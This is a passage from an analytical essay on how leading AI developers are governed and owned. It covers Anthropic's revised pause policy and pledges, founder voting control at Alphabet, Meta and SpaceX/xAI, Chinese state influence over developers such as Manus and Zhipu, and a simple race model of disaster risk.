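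The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to study the strongest models and influence how others use them.

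Critics can reply that a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are close, because that is when a developer is most tempted to neglect safety. The new policy keeps the promise only when the developer has a long lead and would lose little by pausing. Every other developer can give the same reason for not pausing.

The race model helps show when Anthropic's argument is right. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 80% if all three race. If A insists on complete safety whatever the others do, B wins, but its large lead over C lets it adopt a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. A is also better off, because it prefers a fairly safe win by B to a dangerous win of its own.

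Now suppose C also has a capability of 0.9. B and C are level, so once A slows down they drop all precautions, and disaster becomes certain instead of 80% likely. A unilateral pause helps only if the developer that takes the lead is well ahead of the next one. OpenAI and Google were both close to the front in 2026, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that its pause would not have made the race safer.

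Outsiders can't easily check the new condition, though, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and leading developers keep their strongest models private. A developer that wanted to continue could nearly always find a rival close enough to justify doing so.

Anthropic has since made a promise that sounds stronger. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not mention an exception for competitors. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does, which is close to what Amodei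 proposed in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development.

The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model, not that it would slow its progress in general. The prospectus is the better guide to the company's plans, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic has sometimes made large sacrifices for its principles, most clearly in its dispute with the Pentagon. Still, neither the scaling policy nor Amodei's message is legally binding. The trustees can advise on changes to the policy but can't veto them, so their main remedy would be to replace directors afterward.

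### Who would receive the gains

The Trust does not promise the public any of Anthropic's profits. Its special share gives it no claim on them, and the trustees have no power to distribute money. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI for humanity's benefit, which a board could pursue without giving any money away. There is also no limit on what investors can earn.

Two pledges partly fill this gap. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock, worth roughly $55 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund. The founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Together they held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so this pledge was worth about $110 billion.

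If Anthropic had $5 trillion to pay out, like OpenAI in the earlier example, the two pledges would bring charities very roughly $600 billion to $750 billion, depending on how many employee options had become shares. This assumes that the fund and the founders kept their shares until then. The total is more than the $488 billion a company would owe on such a profit under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets, but only about half of the $1.3 trillion that OpenAI's Foundation would receive. The charities' percentage of the profit would also stay the same as the profit grew, instead of rising as it would under the clause.

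Most of this money would come from seven people who can decide which causes to support, so the pledge does little to make the race safer. If they value money given to those causes as highly as money they keep, the pledge doesn't reduce what winning is worth to them.

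## Google, Meta and xAI: developers owned by ordinary companies

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set their companies' governance rules before most of their investors arrived. DeepMind's founders tried to change their company's rules after selling it to Google, which refused. No foundation or trust can outvote the shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta or SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. But one or two founders hold most of the votes at each company, so the other shareholders have little power.

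### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. Smith, writing for the technology site Sifted, puts the price at $400 million, though other reports give higher figures. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Neither company ever announced who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any power over Google. OpenAI's founders reacted to the sale by starting a rival.

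DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for more independence. They worried about a single corporation controlling powerful AI, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. British charities are often companies limited by guarantee, which have no shares, so nobody can buy control of them.

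Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Fudzilla presumes that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future. Google had put billions of dollars into AI, and under a nonprofit structure it might have kept paying for the research without deciding what happened to the results. DeepMind was left with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, so Google would largely be supervising itself.

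DeepMind's managers had little bargaining power, because Google already owned the company and paid for its computers. The law didn't give them any more. In its accounts for 2021, DeepMind reported that its directors had followed section 172 of the British Companies Act, the ordinary duty to promote a company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Directors must also consider employees, customers and others, but the shareholder they served was ultimately Alphabet.

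Alphabet refused DeepMind formal independence in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but DeepMind still largely ran itself. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs the combined laboratory, but Alphabet can replace him. DeepMind probably lost its informal independence because competition from ChatGPT meant Google could no longer let two separate laboratories work at their own pace.

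### Votes at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. On 6 April 2026 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they owned about 748 million Class B shares, which made up 11% of all shares that can vote but gave them 7.48 billion of the 14.18 billion votes, or 52.7%.

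Neither founder has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other or of outside investors. They can keep their joint majority for a long time because Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, and it can issue hundreds of millions of them without diluting the founders' votes.

Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April 2026, with about 13.5% of its Class A and Class B shares, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). He can therefore elect the whole board by himself, whereas Anthropic's founders choose at most three of seven directors.

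Other shareholders want to end these arrangements. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, published by the investor network PRI, contains a proposal to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote at Meta's 2026 meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Barchart reports that holders of just over 92% of the votes took part. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, almost four-fifths of the other votes cast supported it. A similar proposal at Alphabet won 31%, also a clear majority of the votes its founders did not hold.

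Giving every share an equal vote would not necessarily make either company more careful with AI. A proposal for more oversight of Meta's use of data in AI won 10.2% of all votes and about 30% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, so it would have failed even without his. A 2025 proposal on hate on Meta's platforms, which its supporters considered unusually popular, also fell short of a majority of the votes outside his, with just over 46% by the count in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026).

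### When founders and shareholders disagree

A company that maximises profit should drop a project once its shareholders are convinced it loses money, but a founder with most of the votes can carry on. In 2021 Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta and began to spend more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a Meta investor, publicly asked him to limit this to $5 billion a year. He cut thousands of jobs but spent even more on virtual reality the following year.

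Whether this hurt shareholders depends on the dates. An investor who put $100 into Meta at the end of 2020 had $44 two years later and $243 by the end of 2025. The same sum invested in the companies Meta compares itself with became $92 and then $445. Virtual reality was only one reason for the fall in 2022, and AI helped the later recovery. But most public companies would have found it hard to ignore their investors after their shares lost more than half their value.

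The same freedom could serve the public. If Zuckerberg decided a model was too dangerous to release, he could delay it for a year at a cost of billions of dollars, and the other shareholders could not remove him for it. Google's founders have made a costly choice on principle before. In 2010, at Brin's urging, the company stopped censoring its search results in China and gave up most of a growing market. Directors still have legal duties to all shareholders, but courts rarely interfere with a business decision that has a plausible reason.

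Founder control may also make a race worse. Many large investors own shares in several AI companies, so they have less reason to care which one wins. BlackRock, an investment manager, held 6.1% of Alphabet's Class A shares and 7.2% of Meta's in its latest reports to regulators, from early 2024. A founder with most of his fortune and reputation in one company is likely to care much more about losing. If such a founder runs the second-placed developer, the race model implies that the leader will be less careful.

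This argument about incentives assumes that diversified investors would vote to slow a race, but they have shown little sign of doing so. Founder control makes a developer depend on one person's character, and nothing in Alphabet's or Meta's share structure makes it more likely that this person has good character.

### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a for-profit benefit corporation, Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* for The Information. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outside assessment of its progress each year and a public report, according to The Decoder.

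On 9 May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits the news to CNBC, which found the change in state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding purpose, but hardly anyone noticed that his own company had dropped its public purpose. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, and the company's lawyers still described it as one in court.

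The status had never protected the public much, because it gave outsiders no votes and no share of the profits. Its disappearance also shows that rivals cannot safely rely on such a status. Any that considered xAI's public purpose when deciding how hard to race would have been relying on a duty that had already ended.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in 2025 and did not become a benefit corporation again. SpaceX, his rocket company, then bought the combined business and planned to put data centres in orbit, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it listed its shares. He owned 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten, investingLive (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) put his expected share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4%.

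Musk would keep control of SpaceX even if he lost his majority of all the votes. Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, Class B shareholders elect most of the board. Musk can choose those directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, no matter how many Class A shares the company sells to the public. Anthropic's special shares give a similar power to its Trust rather than to a founder.

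Wang reported for Reuters that Musk would also stay on as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of a nine-member board. Of the American developers competing to build AGI in 2023, xAI is now the closest to being completely controlled by one person.

### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

SpaceX's prospectus also revealed that Anthropic, a competitor, was one of its largest customers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity was increasing. The deal gives Anthropic full use of Colossus 1, a data centre built for xAI in Memphis, and would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion if it runs to term, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

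The rent comes to $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. In a normal quarter it would be $3.75 billion, compared with the AI business's $2.47 billion operating loss in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX still has to pay to run the data centre, so not all of the rent is profit. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* estimates that the company could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That seems too optimistic, because the estimate is based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for two newer clusters, which probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips.

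Anthropic depends on the deal as well. The rent is about a fifth of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic was due to pay, mostly for computing power, in the year after September 2026. If Musk could end the lease, he could slow a rival's research without owning any of its shares. But he would lose the rent, and Anthropic could switch to another supplier, though perhaps not quickly.

The lease suggests that SpaceX does not put being first above everything else, because a developer that did would presumably use all its computers to train its own models. Another explanation is that SpaceX needed the money. According to Fortune, it had already committed more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it hoped to raise from its listing, mainly to repaying debts and buying radio spectrum, which left less than $18 billion for AI.

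It is unclear whether this dependence makes the race safer. Rent is fixed, so SpaceX receives the same amount whether Anthropic has a huge success or a modest one. SpaceX's enmity should therefore fall only slightly, because it needs Anthropic only to stay in business. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic rises in value as Anthropic succeeds, which gives Google a stronger reason to mind less if it loses the race to Anthropic.

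The extra computers also make Anthropic more capable. In the race model, this makes the race safer if Anthropic is already ahead. If Anthropic is second, the computers help it catch up, which leaves the leader less room for precautions.

### What the companies have promised

None of the three companies has made a binding promise to share the gains from AGI. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, writes of AI that brings "meaningful and long-term benefits for the company and local communities worldwide", but the same document commits the board to representing the interests of shareholders as a whole. Zuckerberg said in a Meta statement (2026) that the company was on track to "deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". This describes a product, and Meta would decide its price, its limits and who could use it. Musk has often predicted that AI will lead to a "universal high income",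 but he has not said that SpaceX would pay for it.

Alphabet's 2025 profits were large enough to trigger payments under a windfall clause with the illustrative brackets, which start at 0.1% of world output. World output was roughly $117 trillion that year and Alphabet's net income was $132 billion, so it would have owed 1% of the amount above the threshold, or about $150 million. Most of Alphabet's profits still come from advertising, however.

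The largest promise comes from Meta founder Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, who said in 2015 that they would give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives. If Meta had $5 trillion to pay out and he still owned 13.5% of it, those shares would be worth about $670 billion, close to the total from Anthropic's pledges. But the couple choose the causes and the timing, and nobody can enforce the promise.

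Giving shares away does not necessarily reduce Zuckerberg's control either. Meta lists him as controlling the votes of shares owned by CZ Biohub, a research organisation he and his wife founded, although he has no financial interest in those shares. He could in principle give away nearly all his profits from an AGI and still decide how people use it.

### Whether competition spreads the gains by itself

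Defenders of ordinary companies can reply that competition lets the public benefit from AI without having to trust a founder or enforce a charter. If several companies sell similar AI, they have to keep cutting prices, and most of the benefit goes to the people who use it.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose an AGI costs $10 to run on a task worth $100 to a customer. The most its developer can charge depends on the next best model, which in this example also costs $10 to run and sells for $10.

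| Value of the next best model's work | Most the leader can charge | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No other model | $100 | $0 |
| $70 | $40 | $60 |
| $95 | $15 | $85 |
| $100 | $10 | $90 |

Customers gain more when competition is closer, because it lowers prices. In the race model, however, a small lead also makes developers neglect precautions, so a market with three nearly equal developers would be dangerous despite its low prices.

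Current prices may also be misleadingly low. Some developers sell at a loss to compete for customers, so investors are paying for part of what users receive. The companies that survive could raise prices later.

Open weights could protect customers from this. Once a developer publishes a model that does $70 worth of work, anyone with the right computers can offer it for about $10. The leader then can't charge more than $40, even if every other seller goes out of business. But this protection fades as the best private models improve, unless someone keeps publishing better open models.

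Meta may not keep publishing its models. It released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission to use the model. A year later Zuckerberg published a defence of open models. He pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to AI, so it lost little by giving models away. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta released another open-weight model in August 2026, but it has not committed to publishing the next one.

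There may be good reasons for each of these decisions. Publishing a dangerous model is irreversible, and Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he might stop publishing models if they became risky enough. But the safety reason is a serious problem for anyone who relies on open weights to spread the gains from AGI, because it applies most strongly to AGI itself. The public doesn't depend on Meta alone, since Chinese developers also publish strong models, but those developers could stop too.

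Low prices also help people only as customers. Someone who loses a job to AGI may gain less from cheap software than they lose in wages, and people without money or an internet connection gain very little. Competition cannot lower the price of a system that its developer keeps for its own use. A company might earn more by using an AGI to design drugs or trade shares than by renting it to competitors who would do the same.

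## China's state laboratories and the state's hold on private developers

Robin Li has most of the votes at Baidu, much as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, so other shareholders cannot overrule him, but the Chinese government can. Whether Baidu and the other five Chinese companies in the 2023 table were state-controlled or ordinary firms depends on how readily the government would overrule their leaders. The two remaining Chinese entries, the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, are simpler cases because governments founded them.

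### The laboratories that governments founded

In early 2023 it was reasonable to expect that a public laboratory would lead Chinese AI. The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China* (2023) argued that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent cared too much about short-term profit to pay for basic research, so the state had decided to develop the technology itself. The article compared this effort to the American Apollo programme, but the Chinese effort was much less centralised, with city governments in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen each backing their own laboratories.

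The Beijing Academy of AI opened in November 2018. It is a nonprofit directed by the Beijing city and Haidian district governments, according to Peking University. Those governments presumably have to approve its head, but the people in the job have not been career officials. The first, Huang Tiejun, ran a computer science department at Peking University. Wang Zhongyuan, who was in charge by 2024, used to work at Microsoft, as did 15 others among the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom WireScreen (2026) profiles.

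In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's largest model had 1.6 trillion. Feng's *US-China tech war* reports that more than 100 scientists from several organisations worked on Wu Dao 2.0, and describes it as the most sophisticated language model in the world. The number of parameters was a poor basis for that claim, because Wu Dao 2.0 used only a small part of its parameters for each word, whereas GPT-3 used all of its own.

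Wu Dao may have mattered more for the people it trained. Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* that several of its researchers were by then running start-ups. Tang Jie, who led the project, is a founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot. Huang calls such companies a by-product. He described the academy's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" in an interview on a Peking University website (2025). The academy now publishes models and tools for others to build on.

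Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government helped set up in 2020, still trains large models. In February 2026 it published the weights of Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model for scientific problems that uses about 22 billion parameters at a time, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is also a professor at Tsinghua University. In *Towards AI4S 2.0*, he describes general models that can become specialists as a feasible path to AGI. *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026) reports that the laboratory has also launched a shared computing platform for researchers.

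Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is better known for its computers than for its own models. Gao Wen was its director in 2019, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*. In 2021 the laboratory worked with Huawei on a model with 200 billion parameters and with Baidu on one with 260 billion.

In 2020, Beijing's city government, the science ministry and several universities founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a smaller institute whose only mission is AGI. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, its director, Zhu Songchun, has compared it to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, so his institute has stayed out of the competition to build the strongest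 one.

None of these laboratories has shareholders who could demand the profits from an AGI. The governments behind them could publish it for everyone, keep it for the state or hand it to a favoured company. Publishing weights has been the usual choice so far, but officials can change that policy.

### What the plans say about AGI

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean AI with many uses, such as a chatbot, so the statement doesn't prove that China's leaders were thinking of machines that could do most human work.

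Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the same technology on 23 May. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, translate the term in the measures' title as "General Artificial Intelligence". The measures covered computing power, data, models, applications and regulation, which a city would need to attract language-model companies whether or not their models ever became AGI.

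Later national plans are mostly about using AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington's talk of a race to AGI with Beijing's interest in industrial applications. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for over 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. According to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this programme and calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology.

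The claim that Beijing cares more about applications than AGI fits these documents well, but the documents are weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if AGI looked close. Power stations, chips and data centres are useful for both goals, and a government that secretly wanted AGI first would have good reason not to announce it. How officials use scarce resources is more informative. Local governments back rival companies, and RAND criticises the allocation of AI chips as inefficient. If China's leaders thought AGI was near and would be decisive, they would be more likely to concentrate the chips in one or two developers.

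In China, the ambition to build AGI seems to come more from a few founders than from national plans. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot have publicly described AGI as a long-term goal, but most leading Chinese developers focus on commercial products.

### How the state influences private developers

The state's most routine power over private developers is its control over the release of models. Since 2023 developers have had to file any model offered to the Chinese public with regulators before launch, and its output must respect "core socialist values". Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had approved it. Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that the rules probably delay Chinese developers and make their AI less capable. But a company can train a model and use it internally without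 filing anything. The rules could therefore delay the sale of an AGI, but officials would not necessarily learn from them that one existed.

Special shares, often called golden shares, give the state a say inside a company. The stake is typically about 1%, but it can carry a veto over important investments and the choice of executives. Cheng and Lim report that a fund controlled by the internet regulator has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, and that these deals often include a board seat. Like the special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, they give their holder power without a matching share of the profit, but here the holder is a government agency. How much power they give over AI research depends on which subsidiary does the research.

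Larger investments can buy influence too. Cheng and Lim found that the state held an average stake of only 6.17% in late 2024 in 15 companies that the government had named as national AI champions. Ten had no state owners. Without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that was 41.6% state-owned, the average was 3.6%. However, the government chose the champions between 2017 and 2019, so the list leaves out Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

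A minority stake can give a state-owned investor a say in a company's strategy. In 2012, a subsidiary of the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. In return, iFlytek created a board strategy committee and let the subsidiary nominate at least one of its members. The committee advises on research priorities and large investments.

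Start-ups probably need public money more than the big technology companies do. Alibaba alone planned to spend nearly 130 billion yuan a year on AI and cloud infrastructure from 2025 to 2027, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Shanghai's latest support for AI companies adds 1 billion yuan a year. But a city can be an important early backer for a new laboratory. The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reports that the Shanghai government has invested in Pragmatik, founded by the former head of Alibaba's Qwen models. Pragmatik had no model or product at the time.

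The Communist Party also has its own organisation inside private companies. Chinese law requires companies to allow party cells, and large companies often have a party committee. Cheng and Lim focus on personal ties between business leaders and the party. They cite an older study, which found that only five of the founders or controllers of China's top 100 private companies had no formal ties to the party or state. Tencent founder Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have held positions in national political bodies.

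He Jianfeng sits on the board and strategy committee of the insurer Ping An, another of the 15 champions. He is also party secretary and chairman of a state-owned company that holds 5.29% of Ping An. In 2024, Ping An reported adopting all of the committee's suggestions. His role shows that a party official can take part in planning at a large company, but not that he got it to do something its managers opposed. A founder with access to officials can also lobby them.

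Computing power may be the state's strongest means of influencing a developer that is short of it. American export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, and the Chinese government is building a national network that pools computing from public and private data centres. Cities also subsidise computing for AI companies, and Shanghai plans to let some companies pay for it after they use it, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026).

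*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that officials have also told state-linked data centres to move away from the American chip maker Nvidia. This pressure has had mixed results. According to RAND, developers had trained fewer than ten models on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, by June 2025. Chinese companies were still stockpiling Nvidia's chips, smuggling them in and building data centres abroad where they could use them. The state can evidently struggle to change companies' behaviour with guidance alone when they strongly prefer a foreign product.

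### The undoing of the Manus sale

The state used two harsher powers, over foreign deals and over travel, against Manus, which was not even one of China's leading developers. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports with little supervision, and it relied on models that other companies had trained.

Butterfly Effect, the parent company of the AI agent Manus, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Manus launched in March 2025, the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The company then closed its Chinese offices, dismissed employees and became a Singapore company, which let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In late December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

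Chinese regulators began to review Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026 to determine whether it had broken laws on exports and technology transfer (Small 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). In March the authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, banned foreign investment in Manus and ordered the companies to cancel the sale. By then Meta had paid for Manus and built the startup's technology into some products (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

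Beijing claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because engineers in China had built its technology, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The article also reports that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company, whereas The Decoder reports that the core team had moved to Singapore. If the team had moved, Beijing's claim extends even to companies that move their staff abroad. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, expects founders to conclude that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

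On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company planned to delete data that certain users had created since the sale to Meta. By October Manus had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

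The case shows that the Chinese state can reverse a completed sale to one of the world's richest companies. The travel ban presumably helped, because Manus could hardly operate as part of Meta while two of its founders could not leave China. A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that the order was meant mainly to deter similar deals and to gain leverage before a summit with President Donald Trump. IBTimes UK cites a report that Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, now need government approval before they take American capital.

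But the order only cancelled a sale, without giving the state shares in Manus, replacing its managers or telling them what to build. The United States can also block foreign purchases on national security grounds, so this power alone does not make a developer state-controlled. Preventing founders from travelling during a commercial review is much more unusual, and it could be very effective against researchers whose knowledge is worth more than their company's assets.

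### What 6,000 filings reveal

China's registration system also helps outsiders see who builds AI there. *China's AI Landscape*, by Qian, examines two sets of records, more than 6,000 in total, up to November 2025. The first set covers generative models, including models that companies trained from scratch, modified versions of open models, and products that run on someone else's model. The second covers specific services that generate text, images, sound or video.

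Private companies have filed most models and most products every year since 2023. They include Alibaba and other technology companies, the tutoring company TAL, and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State-owned companies have become more active but are still far behind. China Mobile had three models in the records, China Telecom had five, and the computer maker Inspur had seven.

Public institutions mostly build tools for narrow purposes. Tongji University's engineers filed a model called CivilGPT, and state-controlled banks filed seven customer service assistants. Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the few that build general-purpose models. In 2023, The Diplomat expected almost the opposite, with public laboratories making the breakthroughs and companies turning them into products.

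The filings have serious limits as evidence about AGI. Each family of models normally appears once, so DeepSeek's successive models count as one entry, as does a university's engineering assistant. Military research, systems for a company's own use and products sold only abroad do not appear. Dates are unreliable because registration usually takes two to five months.

Qian concludes that private companies, not the state, drive development. The records support the claim that private companies do most of the building, but they are much weaker evidence that those companies have the final say, because every company in the records had to ask the state for permission and government funds held shares in some of them.

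### Zhipu, a company with many public backers

Zhipu is hard to classify as either a private company or a state developer. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, a public university, in 2019. In 2024 the venture arm of Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, joined a $400 million investment in it, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024). City-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested the following year, although Zhipu is based in Beijing. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

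These public investors have different aims. A city fund usually seeks jobs, tax revenue and prestige for its own city, so Hangzhou's aims may conflict with Chengdu's, and either may differ from the central government's. More than thirty provincial governments support favoured AI companies, and Lin describes these governments as competing with one another. Anhui's plan for AI gives regional competition as the reason for its investments.

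As shareholders, the cities would receive part of any profits from an AGI that Zhipu built. This is a kind of public claim on the gains, but it belongs to the few local governments that invested, and their residents have no right to a payment. The listing also brings in investors who expect returns. Zhipu's owners therefore have different interests, and the central government could overrule all of them through a regulator without owning any shares.

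### Command or loose steering

On one reading, the Chinese state leaves developers alone only until it wants something from them. Even Lin, who rejects the idea that Beijing plans everything, accepts that it can legally compel companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Because the state can intervene this suddenly, years of apparent freedom are weak evidence that a developer is independent.

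On the other reading, the developers are rivals that the state steers loosely. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies hire away each other's researchers, and local governments pay for competing projects. Yu calls this "managed pluralism" and cites an official slogan in which the government builds the stage and companies put on the show. Cheng and Lim also describe a system in which the state relies more on incentives than commands.

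Much of this evidence fits both readings. A government with complete authority might still welcome a price war, because cheap AI helps it meet its adoption targets. Only cases in which the state and a powerful developer want different things can show which reading is right.

| Evidence to look for | If the state can command | If it mostly steers |
|---|---|---|
| An order that costs every developer money, such as a ban on publishing weights | All comply quickly | Some delay, bargain for exceptions or move work abroad |
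| Scarce chips | Officials take them from one private developer and give them to another | Companies keep what they buy |
| Strong unreleased models | Officials can inspect them and decide how to use them | Officials first see them when the company files for a public launch |
| A founder who publicly opposes policy but breaks no law | Loses control of the company | Keeps control |

The Manus and Ant cases show that the state can stop a company from doing something very profitable. The slow move to Huawei's chips suggests that it is less able to make companies do something they think will put them behind competitors. Loose steering is the better description of how Chinese developers work today, but it may be a poor prediction for AGI, because the state would then have far more reason to use its powers. The state could probably seize a finished system or forbid its release, but it could not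 produce a breakthrough by ordering researchers to make one.

The difference affects the chance of disaster in the race model. Suppose an American leader has a capability of 1.0, and the strongest Chinese company has a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 60%, as in the earlier example with the same lead and enmity. Suppose instead that the Chinese government combines several developers into one project with a capability of 0.9, and regards an American success as no better than a disaster. The leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

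A government that could force its developers to work together could also make them all slow down. Competing Chinese companies could not credibly promise foreign rivals that they would slow down, because each would worry that the others might not. If China's leaders wanted an agreement with other governments, strong state control would therefore make it easier to enforce inside China. Foreign governments would still need a way to check on laboratories whose best models are secret.

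## DeepSeek: a private developer that took state money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund, which trades using computer models. For about three years he funded DeepSeek's research mainly through High-Flyer (Inc. Russia, 2026) and accepted no outside investors. DeepSeek calls itself a research team "dedicated to exploring AGI" and says it follows an open-source approach.

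Under the two-way split of 2023, DeepSeek would have counted as state-controlled simply because it was Chinese, although the state did not own it. It did not behave much like a profit-maximising firm either, because its owner, Liang, had no outside shareholders to satisfy and was in little hurry for revenue. Nor was it charter-bound, since no legal duty ranked a public purpose above Liang's returns. DeepSeek worked towards AGI because he wanted it to, and he could have changed that aim whenever he liked.

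### Why Liang began to accept investors

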